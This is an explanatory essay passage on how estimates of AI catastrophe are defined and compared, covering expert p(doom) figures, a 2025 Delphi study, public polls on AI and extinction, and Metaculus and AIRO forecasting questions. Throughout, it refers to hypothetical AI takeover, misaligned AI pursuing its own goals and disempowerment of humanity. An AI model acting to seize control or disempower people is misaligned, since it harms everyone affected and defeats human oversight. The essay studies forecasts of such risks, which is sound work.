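Greenblatt's definitions are unusual. Extinction counts if it happens within 300 years after the takeover. People who agree to have their minds copied into computers count as alive, but a person counts as dead if an AI rewires their brain without consent and turns them into a very different person.

Others expect far more deaths. As Levin argues in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, humans would fight back, so AI would probably cause either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. He gives a 29% chance that everyone dies or that only a tiny remnant survives in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If AI does take over, he expects about 89% of people to die. That figure is consistent with treating the 63% as futures without a takeover and assuming that about half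 of humanity dies in the middle group:

(29% + 8% × 0.5) / (29% + 8%) ≈ 89%

On that reading, the chance that a takeover leads to extinction or near-extinction is 29/37, or about 78%, roughly three times Greenblatt's figure for extinction. If both men gave takeover a 20% chance, Greenblatt would report a 5% risk of extinction and the other man nearly 16%. Greenblatt doesn't think disagreements of this size should change what people do, because a takeover would be terrible even if everyone survived it. They matter more for interpreting claims about extinction, such as Hubinger's estimate from September 2026.

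Among the estimates below, only Carlsmith's have a calendar deadline:

| Author | Outcome | Causes counted | Time horizon | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | AI systems that humans build, or their successors | Almost all within ten years of powerful AI | Powerful AI exists | 22% |
| Christiano | Most humans die | Takeover, war, terrorism | Ten years after powerful AI | Powerful AI exists | 20% |
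| Christiano | Humanity's future irreversibly damaged | Any, during rapid technological change | Ten years after powerful AI | Powerful AI exists | 46% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe through disempowerment | Power-seeking AI | 2070 | None | About 5% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Existential catastrophe through disempowerment | Power-seeking AI | 2070 | None | Above 10% |
| Clarke and colleagues | Existential catastrophe | Any that better choices about AI could have avoided | None stated | None | 10% (median) |
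| Alexander | AI wants to eliminate humanity and could not be stopped | Misaligned AI | None stated | AI passes the point of no return | 20% |
| Alexander | The above, or another permanent loss of potential | Misaligned AI, abhorrent regimes, bioweapons, nuclear war | None stated | AI passes the point of no return | 44% |
| Greenblatt | Extinction | AI takeover | 300 years after takeover | Takeover happens | 25% |

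## The 2025 Delphi study: risk with and without mitigation

Christiano and Alexander each gave a second, higher estimate for a world that makes less effort to prevent disaster. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland made a similar comparison by asking 272 experts to estimate 24 separate risks from AI over the next five years, with and without new safety measures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without new measures, compared with five risks if the measures were in place.

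### What the panel estimated

A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds, in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and can revise their own. Anonymity should make people less likely to defer to a famous colleague. This study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Experts gave estimates and reasons in the first round, and in later rounds they saw charts of the panel's answers and read other members' explanations. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three.

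The 24 risks range from scams and biased decisions to AI-designed weapons and systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. Only 34 rated environmental harm, while 163 rated the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach decisions. For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The published probabilities are means, and Saeri and colleagues note that experts disagreed sharply about how many points to assign to the catastrophic level.

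Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage on one of eight other scales. These include privacy and democracy, with permanent authoritarian rule as the example for democracy. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some AI risks already cost more than that each year.

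This threshold is much lower than the one in the 2022 forecasting tournament, where a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths. The tournament's AI experts gave that a 0.35% chance by 2030, whereas the Delphi panel gave a 21.5% chance to catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities alone. The panel's figure is about 60 times higher, but it includes disasters with less than a hundredth of the deaths, or with none, so it can't be read as a p(doom) in any of the usual senses.

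The 24 probabilities also can't be added up, because the categories overlap and one disaster could make others more likely. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. Without independence, the panel's average estimates are consistent with a chance as low as 21.5%, the largest single figure. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high.

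### How the two scenarios were worded

In the business-as-usual scenario, organizations and governments continue what they already do and "do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". In the pragmatic mitigations scenario, they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The means for six of the risks are below, with the business-as-usual figure for environmental harm taken from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*.

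| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 29% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The fall from 18 risks to five sounds larger than the changes in the table because it depends on the 10% threshold, which Saeri and colleagues chose only as a reference point. Three of the five remaining risks are at 12% and two are at 11%, so slightly lower answers would have brought the count to zero. With a 5% threshold, the count would hardly have changed, because all 24 risks had a probability of about 5% or more in both scenarios.

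Each expert who rated a risk did so under both scenarios, so the lower estimates with mitigations reflect the change of scenario rather than a change of panel. However, seeing the two scenarios side by side may have led experts to feel that the estimate with mitigations should be lower, whatever they thought of the measures. The large fall for competition may also be partly built into the question, because companies and governments that are making sensible efforts to reduce risk are presumably already competing less intensely.

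Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second scenario short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would influence answers without meaning much even to experts. They acknowledge that, as a result, one expert may have imagined a few voluntary audits and another a licensing system for advanced models.

"Business as usual" is ambiguous too. The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, replaces the phrase with "under current trajectories" beneath a headline finding, and a summary by MIT Sloan also refers to current trajectories. But keeping current practices is different from continuing current trends. If spending on AI safety were doubling every two years, extending that trend to 2030 would give a figure nearly six times as high as keeping spending at its 2025 level.

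The panel's results include no probability that the mitigations will happen, so readers can't combine the estimates for the two scenarios into an overall estimate. Events could also fall outside both scenarios, for example if governments repealed existing rules or halted the development of advanced AI.

### Toby Ord's one in ten

Toby Ord's estimates do allow for what people will probably do. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he gave AI that doesn't share human values a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He explained the figure to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He thought there was about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that they would then lose control of their future in a harmful way:

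50% × 20% = 10%

Ord expected people to take AI more seriously as it became more powerful and as near misses showed what it could do. He put the total for all existential risks, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war, at one in six. He would have put it at one in three if humanity mostly went on ignoring the dangers. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which people will probably remove before pulling the trigger.

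Ord's one in three is an estimate of total risk, not of the risk from AI, though it is sometimes useful for thinking about AI. Ord wrote in the book that his figures would have been "substantially higher" under business as usual, but he didn't give a separate number for each risk. If the risk from AI doubled along with the total, it would be one in five. That calculation assumes humanity's response would reduce every risk by the same proportion.

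The outcome under discussion can also change easily in conversation, as it did in the interview. Wiblin introduced Ord's table of estimates as chances of human extinction, but Ord later said that he was "not claiming that AI is an extinction risk", because even a badly flawed AI might have reasons to keep people alive. Ord also says an existential catastrophe occurs when humanity's potential is lost, which may be long before anyone dies.

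Rohin Shah has also given 10%, but on a different baseline. An interviewer asked how likely things were to go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that", and Shah said about 90%. A commenter on *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* noticed that the post had shortened the condition to "without additional intervention", which left out whose intervention was meant. Another report of his estimate specified intervention by current longtermists, people who prioritize humanity's long-term future, and defined the outcome as extinction by AI systems working against humans.

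Shah and Ord both give a figure of 10%, but their estimates differ roughly fourfold when put on the same assumptions. Comparing his figure with Ord's, Shah reasoned that if action by longtermists halved the risk, his all-things-considered estimate would be 5%, and only very slightly higher if AGI were sure to arrive this century. Ord's estimate, assuming AGI arrives this century, is 20%. Shah called his 5% "very made up" and thought a factor of four was small given the uncertainty.

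### Combining the two baselines

An all-things-considered estimate needs three numbers: the risk if people make the effort, the risk if they don't, and the chance that they will. With C for the catastrophe and E for the effort:

P(C) = P(E) × P(C given E) + P(not E) × P(C given not E)

Suppose the risk is 30% without the effort and 5% with it, and there is a 60% chance that the effort happens. Then:

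60% × 5% + 40% × 30% = 3% + 12% = 15%

Four-fifths of the remaining risk comes from futures in which nobody makes the effort. But an all-things-considered answer of 15% also fits very different beliefs:

| Risk without effort | Chance of effort | Risk with effort | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 5% | 15% |
| 60% | 90% | 10% | 15% |
| 15% | 60% | 15% | 15% |

In the second row, the effort lowers the risk by 50 percentage points, compared with 25 in the first. But the effort is already likely, so making it certain would lower the overall estimate by only five points, compared with ten in the first row. Cancelling it would raise the estimate by 45 points. In the third row, the effort has no effect on the risk.

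Real estimates are harder to combine because the mitigation effort, like the economic growth in the 2023 project, can also be evidence about the danger. If governments act only after a serious accident, the risk could be higher in worlds where they make the effort than in worlds where they don't, even if every measure reduces it.

### Estimates that change their own outcome

Ord published his estimates partly in the hope that people would respond to them. That makes a risk estimate unlike a forecast of an eclipse, because the announcement can affect the event. In the worked example, suppose that the chance of the effort is always four times the published estimate, up to a maximum of 100%:

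| Published estimate | Resulting chance of effort | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 25% |
| 15% | 60% | 15% |
| 25% | 100% | 5% |

Suppose publishing an estimate of 5% reassures people so much that the risk rises to 25%, while publishing 25% frightens them enough to lower it to 5%. In this example, only an estimate of 15% is still correct after people react to it. Nobody knows how published estimates actually affect the risk, and one more among hundreds probably has little effect. But a forecaster who expects to be influential can't give an accurate all-things-considered estimate without predicting how people will respond to it.

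Publishing both conditional figures avoids this problem, because "30% without the effort and 5% with it" can remain true however people react. But Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that it is often unclear what "business as usual" means, whereas an all-things-considered estimate is what people normally mean by a probability.

Warnings can also make things worse. Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander's former blog, ran a review of Ord's book that opens with the story of King Croesus. The oracle at Delphi told Croesus that he would destroy a great empire, and he went to war and destroyed his own. Estimates of AI risk could have a similar effect if a government took them as evidence of how powerful AI will be and hurried to build it first. Ord pointed out that nuclear weapons appealed to the states that built them partly because they were so destructive.

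For this reason he was cautious about hoping that obvious danger would make people stop. He thought nobody would switch on a system that was certain to cause disaster, but that the evidence would probably never be so clear. If careful people put the risk at 20%, some developers will put it at 2%, and those developers are the most likely to go ahead.

A warning that works can look mistaken afterwards. Climate change is a partial example. Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* explains that the world is no longer on the worst of the standard paths for greenhouse gas emissions, and that some of the improvement came from people's efforts. Scientists have also found that an extreme response of the climate to those emissions is less likely than they had feared. Only this finding counts against the earlier business-as-usual estimates, because it showed that the risk had been lower all along, whereas people's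 efforts reduced the risk. If AI causes no catastrophe this century, people will need to make the same distinction before they conclude that the pessimists were wrong.

### Choosing a baseline

Business-as-usual estimates are a reasonable starting point for setting priorities, because they show which dangers would be worst if neglected. An all-things-considered estimate can make a problem look small because others are expected to work on it. Ord suggested that his headline figure should perhaps have been one in three, since that figure shows how much there is to gain from acting.

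Extra work wouldn't always reduce the largest risk most. In the Delphi results, environmental harm is below dangerous capabilities and weapons under business as usual, but level with them under pragmatic measures. That could mean environmental harm needs stronger measures, or that money would achieve more elsewhere. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures would work, and they say the differences between the scenarios can't show how easy each risk is to reduce.

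Judging a policy requires two risk estimates that differ only in whether the policy is adopted. Marcus Williams's 70% assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown, and the Harvard audience was told to imagine AI companies proceeding "largely unimpeded", so both provide only the estimate without a policy. The Delphi study provides both estimates, but it describes the mitigations too generally to show whether any particular law would be worth passing.

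The all-things-considered estimate is usually the right one for planning one's own life. Someone deciding whether to save for a pension can't choose how governments will respond to AI, so they should allow for both action and inaction. In the worked example, that person should use 15%, because 30% assumes that nobody will act and 5% assumes that action is certain. The Delphi figures would be less suitable, since a catastrophe that cost $100 billion might not affect the pension.

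## Opinion polls on AI and human extinction

Pollsters rarely ask the general public for a probability. They usually ask whether people agree with a statement, how worried they are, or whether something is likely, and report the share of people who gave each answer, which is not a probability.

The same public can look calm or alarmed depending on which question pollsters ask. Jain, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument in May and June 2026. Of those voters, 27% called extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues. Three months later, Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported on a poll for Politico in which people rated the size of the risk. Neither poll measured the indifference or terror described in these titles.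 A voter may think extinction likely and still put prices or health care first, because the next election seems more likely to affect those.

### One public in the spring of 2023

The think tank Rethink Priorities asked Americans several kinds of question within two months, so its results are the easiest to compare. In its June 2023 poll, people read a statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading AI researchers and executives had just signed the statement.

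Elsey and Moss (2023), in *U.S. public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, analyzed answers from 2,407 adults. They recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and used a statistical model to adjust the results to the US population. As in the AI Impacts surveys, the invitation was vague, mentioning only "current attitudes". The April poll, *U.S. Public Opinion of AI Policy and Risk* (2023), used the same method with 2,444 adults.

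| Question | Month | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do you agree with the CAIS statement? | June | 59% agree, 26% disagree |
| Do you support it? | June | 58% support, 22% oppose |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction by 2100? | June | Median 15%, mean 26% |
| How much do you worry about AI's negative effects in daily life? | June | 68% "only a little bit" or not at all |
| How likely is extinction from AI within 50 years? | April | 22% at least "moderately likely" |
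| How likely is it within ten years? | April | 9% at least "moderately likely" |
| Which cause of human extinction is the most likely? | April | 4% AI, 42% nuclear war |

Campaigners for regulation could quote the 59%, and those against it the 4%. Opinion probably didn't change much between the two polls, since the answers about daily worry were almost the same in both.

Most of these results are compatible. A person who gives nuclear war a 10% chance of ending humanity and AI a 5% chance, and rarely thinks about either, could agree with the statement, report little worry and pick nuclear war as the most likely cause.

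The probabilities are harder to reconcile with the verbal answers. About half of the public gave extinction by 2100 a chance of 15% or more, but only 22% had called it at least moderately likely within 50 years. The later deadline explains part of the difference, and some people may consider 15% only "slightly likely". In June, 13% of people gave a probability of exactly zero, whereas 66% had chosen "not at all likely" in April, apparently for the ten-year question, so many people must use "not at all likely" to include small probabilities.

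As in other surveys on AI risk, a minority of high answers pulled the mean up, while the most common answer was about 1%. Elsey and Moss therefore recommend publishing the whole distribution, and warn that the answers could depend heavily on the wording and the answer options. If they had asked for odds instead of percentages, the median might have been far lower, as it was for the college graduates surveyed in 2022.

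Like support for a slowdown, agreement with the statement can't be converted into a probability. People can also reject the statement while accepting the risk. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, only 23.4% of those who explained their disagreement rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Others thought different threats were more urgent, and 8.8% expected AI to stay under human control. Surveys can show how agreement relates to probability estimates by asking the same people for both, as Kestin and Soares did at Harvard.

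### Choosing the most likely cause

In the April ranking, AI came last among the five named causes at 4%, behind nuclear war (42%), climate change (27%), asteroids (9%) and pandemics (8%). But respondents could choose only one cause, so the poll didn't record their second choices. AI could have received the same 4% even if most people would have ranked it just behind nuclear war.

In August 2025 the polling company YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to select up to three causes they thought were "the most likely to cause human extinction". Nuclear war was chosen by 55%, and "robots / artificial intelligence" again ranked fifth, with 16%. Allowing three choices instead of one probably explains much of the rise from 4%, although opinion may also have changed in two years. A zombie apocalypse got 3% and an alien invasion 2%, so results of a few percent may partly reflect jokes and careless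 clicks.

Choices also followed party lines. In the 2023 poll, Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to pick climate change, and Republicans were more likely to pick nuclear war. A commenter suspected that some people were choosing the danger their side is supposed to worry about, without comparing probabilities. Such answers would reflect the issues people associate with their party and would be very weak evidence of how dangerous they think AI is.

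### Concern about "the end of the human race"

Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI is rare. YouGov, which has the longest series on extinction, asks Americans how concerned they are, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Respondents can answer very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned, or "not sure".

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
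|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

The first poll had 20,810 respondents, according to YouGov, and most later ones had between 1,000 and 2,000. The smaller polls each had a margin of error of about four points, so the rise from 36% to 43% is probably real, but the rise from 43% to 45% could easily be chance. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 18% were very concerned, 27% somewhat, 22% not very and 16% not at all, and 18% were not sure. Overall concern was therefore about the same as three years earlier.

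By September 2026, opinion had split along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worry about this had risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The comparison uses the same question, so a change of wording cannot explain the split.

Repeating the question doesn't remove its ambiguity. *U.S. Public Opinion of AI Policy and Risk* points out that "how concerned" could mean how probable people think extinction is, how bad they think it would be, or how anxious they feel. A calm person who puts the risk at 20% and an anxious one who puts it at 0.1% might both answer "somewhat concerned". The answers about daily worry suggest that fewer people regularly worry about AI than say they are concerned. In June 2025, 43% were concerned, but two months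 later only 16% put AI among their three most likely causes of extinction.

### Likely, risky or threatening

Other pollsters have described the outcome differently and used different scales. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) gives results from a Yahoo News/YouGov poll of 1,770 adults. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers the Politico poll, which Public First ran with 2,064 adults. The table compares them with Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and some of the polls above.

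| Poll | Possibility | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | AI causes human extinction | Very or somewhat likely | 44% |
| Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025 | AI destroys humanity | Very or somewhat likely | 53% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | AI causes the end of the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 45% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Humanity goes extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |
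| Politico, September 2026 | Advanced AI could destroy humanity | At least a moderate risk | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

None of these questions has a deadline, although people answered very differently for the two periods in Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll.

The outcomes also differ. Something can threaten human survival without ending it, and "could potentially" weakens the claim further, so it is not surprising that Quinnipiac's figure is the highest. "Destroy humanity" might mean killing everyone or ruining society. The last two polls also took place after Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger's warnings of 8 September, which may have raised the numbers regardless of wording.

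Politico's result depends on which answers are counted. 17% called the risk "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate. The first two answers add up to 37%, and all three add up to 63%. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) used the larger total and described a judgment about risk as fear. "Moderate risk" has no agreed numerical meaning, and for an outcome as bad as extinction, some people would use it for a 1% chance. In September 2026, YouGov asked people in Britain whether AI ending all human life is "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". This wording is also ambiguous, since someone who gives it a 2% chance could choose either answer.

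Quinnipiac also asked which kind of harm to humanity concerned people more, and 52% chose misuse of AI by humans, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Much of the 73% may therefore be concern about misuse, which narrow definitions of AI doom leave out. In another poll from that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But harming people is a much lower threshold than extinction, so this result doesn't show that most Americans expect doom.

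The gap between the parties also varies with the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk, a gap of 10 points. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from the following week, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", a gap of 24 points. The phrase "risks of AI" can include lost jobs as well as extinction.

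### Few wording experiments

None of these pollsters has published a split-sample test that changes only the wording of a question about extinction. The closest comparisons either concern policy or lack random assignment.

In 2023 YouGov tried three framings of a question about pausing some AI research, and support ranged only from 58% to 61%. One framing mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause, and another included a short statement of the opposing view. Rethink Priorities told respondents only that "some" leaders had signed, included the opposing view of other leaders, and found 51% support. The lower figure may be partly due to its different sample.

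Everyone in the CAIS poll was asked both whether they agreed with the statement and whether they supported it, with a random half seeing each question first. The choice of verb made little difference. With "support" instead of "agree", the positive share was one point lower, the negative share was four points lower, and the neutral share was 18% instead of 12%.

A much larger difference appeared when pollsters described AI itself differently. Monmouth University, which called it "computers that can think for themselves", found early in 2023 that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Rethink Priorities found 48% that April. Its question also had more answer options, and the samples differed, so nobody knows how much of the 39-point gap comes from the description. An inexpensive experiment that randomly assigned the two descriptions would settle this.

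In 2026, YouGov also repeated its question about the end of the human race with "a technology" in place of AI. The result was 41%, compared with 45% for AI that spring, even though the broader category includes AI. The gap is small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, it resembles the AI Impacts result in which researchers gave higher estimates for a narrower cause.

### Sources of distortion

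Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. In the Yahoo News/YouGov poll, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. But Android Central reports that 61% also thought it likely that AI would keep improving and "never surpass human intelligence". If everyone rated both claims, at least 63% + 61% − 100% = 24% called both likely. The claims could both be true, since people might lose control of a system less intelligent than they are, but it is doubtful that a quarter of the public had that in mind. Pollsters can reduce the problem by making people choose between opposing claims. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), for example, respondents choose whether human doctors will still be better than AI at managing treatment in 10–20 years or AI will be at least as good.

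When a pollster asks for a percentage, some people write 50% to mean "I have no idea". Suppose a fifth of the respondents in the CAIS poll did this. They would contribute 10 of the 26 points in the mean, and the mean for everyone else would be (26 − 10) / 0.8 = 20%. Excluding them would also lower the median, because their answers were all above it. A "don't know" option would help to separate these people from those who think the chances are even.

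Offering a "not sure" option can also change the headline figure for a question about concern. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 18% chose "not sure", while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Excluding the unsure respondents would raise YouGov's figure from 45% to about 54%. This accounts for roughly a third of the gap between the two polls, if those respondents would otherwise have split the same way as everyone else.

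Earlier questions can also influence answers to later ones. In April 2023 YouGov put its extinction question third in a three-question poll. In 2026 the same question followed a long list of possible harms, including deepfakes, surveillance and weapons, each with the same scale of concern. That list could have made people more worried, or made extinction seem far-fetched by comparison. The results, 46% in 2023 and 45% in 2026, give no sign of a large effect, but a real change in opinion could have cancelled one out. YouGov left 55 questions out of the published 2026 results, so readers can't know everything respondents had seen.

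People may also hide views they find embarrassing. To check for this, Rethink Priorities asked respondents in April 2023 to guess what share of Americans would consider extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, while 9% of respondents considered it that likely themselves. Some respondents may have been reluctant to admit their own fears, but they may also have overestimated other people's.

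Finally, a sponsor may want a particular result. Rethink Priorities paid for its own polls and hoped they would inform advocacy on AI risk. Its press release led with support for regulation and for making AI risk a global priority, not with the low level of worry. But its questions don't seem slanted towards alarm, since its more balanced description of the proposed pause produced less support than YouGov's versions. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors regulation, also commissions polls. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives 13 pages of numbered questions and answers from a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. Readers can check these for leading wording, which they can't do with a press release that gives only a single percentage.

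## Forecasting questions that count deaths

Unlike a poll that asks how concerned people are, a forecasting platform eventually has to settle its questions, so each one needs a measurable outcome, a threshold and a deadline. For AI catastrophe, the outcome is usually the number of deaths or the fall in population.

### Three linked questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit probabilities and see the group's combined forecast. Its Ragnarök series began in October 2018. *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018) set the series' basic threshold. The answer is "yes" if the human population, including anyone living off Earth, falls by at least 10% within five years.

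Two other questions in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* build on this one. The first is whether such a catastrophe, if it happens, will have resulted "principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". The second is whether, if there is an AI catastrophe, the population will fall by at least 95% over a period of up to 25 years.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | Opened | Due to be settled |
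|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the population fall by 10% within five years, before 2100? | 35% | 413 | October 2018 | January 2100 |
| If so, will AI be the cause? | 25% | 468 | October 2018 | January 2100 |
| If AI is the cause, will the population fall by 95%? | 30% | 304 | January 2019 | June 2101 |

The first and last forecasts date from about October 2025. Multiplying the three figures gives the probability of near-extinction caused by AI:

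35% × 25% × 30% ≈ 2.6%

The first two forecasts alone give an 8.8% chance of an AI catastrophe of any size above the threshold. But different people answered each question, so these products may not match anyone's beliefs. They are also unstable. In October 2024 the three forecasts were 30%, 37% and 68%, which multiply to 7.5%. Most of the change since then came from the 95% question in Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series*. Its forecast dropped from 68% to 45% while only 15 more people took part, and the middle half of the answers then ranged from 13% to 86%, according to Metaculus. By August 2025 the forecast was 22%.

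Some readers have complained that Metaculus contradicts itself, but its 2.6% forecast for a 95% fall in population is compatible with its 1% forecast for extinction from any cause in *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017). A 95% fall would leave about 400 million people. A forecast listed beside Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct, will another intelligent civilization evolve while Earth remains habitable?* (2022) gives a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years of a fall below that number, and 22% of 2.6% is about 0.6%.

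### AIRO and its ladder of harms

The Forecasting Research Institute now puts similar questions to language models. On 11 September 2026 it launched a dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which it updates weekly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his research on superforecasters, is part of the project.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, with only one model per family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web, chooses what to read and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The published forecast is the median of the four models' probabilities.

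At AIRO's highest level, a catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, and an AI catastrophe is one in which AI was the "proximate cause". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the models' forecasts from 10 September. The table also shows how human experts on LEAP, the institute's regular panel, answered a similar question in May and June.

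| Deadline | Any cause, models | AI, models | AI, human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.04% | 0.01% | – |
| 2030 | 1.1% | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 8.5% | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 19% | 12.3% | 5% |

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gives the models' AI forecast for 2050 as less than 5%. That forecast may have changed in a weekly update, although the all-cause figure Harford reports is the same as at launch.

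For 2050, the models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of the four forecasts was 6%, so the other two averaged 6% and both must have been at least 4.5%, well above Opus 5's.

The models' 12.3% for AI catastrophe by 2100 is fairly close to the 8.8% implied by Metaculus, but the estimates for other causes are much further apart, at about 7% in AIRO and 26% on Metaculus. AI therefore makes up about two-thirds of the total risk in AIRO and a quarter on Metaculus.

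The 12.3% isn't comparable with the median of 10% that Kauk obtained from language models, because Kauk's question had no deadline and covered permanent disempowerment, which AIRO covers in a separate question. But Kauk's study is a reason not to read much into small weekly changes on the dashboard, because nearly half of the variance in single answers came from differences between repeated runs of the same model at the same setting.

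The institute's launch post misreports Dario Amodei's 25% estimate that things will go "really, really badly" as a 25% chance of human extinction, and contrasts it with the experts' much lower figures for catastrophe.

At its lower thresholds, AIRO forecasts the cumulative harm from AI-related incidents, including cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics and misaligned AI. Harford puts the lowest threshold at a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Illness or economic damage can also reach each of these thresholds, so the models' forecasts for them don't cover deaths alone. For example, $220 billion in damage counts the same as 100,000 deaths, which works out to $2.2 million per death.

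Other surveys equate deaths and dollars at very different rates. One LEAP question set the threshold at 50 deaths or $100 billion, which is $2 billion per death. The Delphi study used a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count the same as 50 deaths in LEAP, about 45,000 in AIRO and a million in the Delphi study.

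### Four hard cases

Suppose a terrorist uses an AI system to design a virus that kills two billion people within a year. The Metaculus population question would resolve as "yes", but it's unclear whether AI would count as the cause. That question's title refers to an AI "failure-mode", and a system that did what the terrorist asked has not obviously failed. Under AIRO's rule, the person who released the virus may be a more "proximate" cause than the system that helped design it.

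A different Metaculus question, on whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, has a clearer test. The event must have been extremely unlikely "but for" the substantial involvement of AI in the year before it. This test settles most cases, but a virus that AI helped design 18 months before its release might not qualify.

Such cases could be common. The play-money prediction market Manifold has a question titled *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*. One commenter there thought an AI-built pandemic was the most likely way for AI to kill that many people without killing everyone, and asked, "Would that even count?"

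In 2025, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked about epidemics rather than AI's role in them, so nobody would have to decide afterwards whether AI had caused a particular epidemic. The median forecast among 46 experts in biology and biosecurity was a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that language models had gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

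In the next case, people gradually stop having children because they prefer the company of AI systems. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so even if all births stopped, the population would at first shrink by less than 4% in five years. The decline would cross the Metaculus threshold only decades later, when most people still alive were old. It would presumably never count under AIRO, since no event would have killed anyone.

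A permanent AI takeover that killed nobody would not count in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project with skeptical and concerned forecasters, just as it would not have counted in the 2022 tournament. The institute had wanted the project to cover permanent dystopias but struggled to write satisfactory resolution criteria for them.

Suppose AI-driven wars and famines kill an extra 2% of the population every year for twenty years, nearly three billion people. With births and other deaths at today's rates, the population would shrink by about 1.2% a year, or 6% over any five years, so the Metaculus question would resolve as "no". LEAP's rule requires more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period to die by its end. Read literally, this includes ordinary deaths, which would bring the total to about 13%, so the answer would be "yes". AIRO's launch post gives no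 period, so the answer would depend on whether twenty years of deaths count as a single event.

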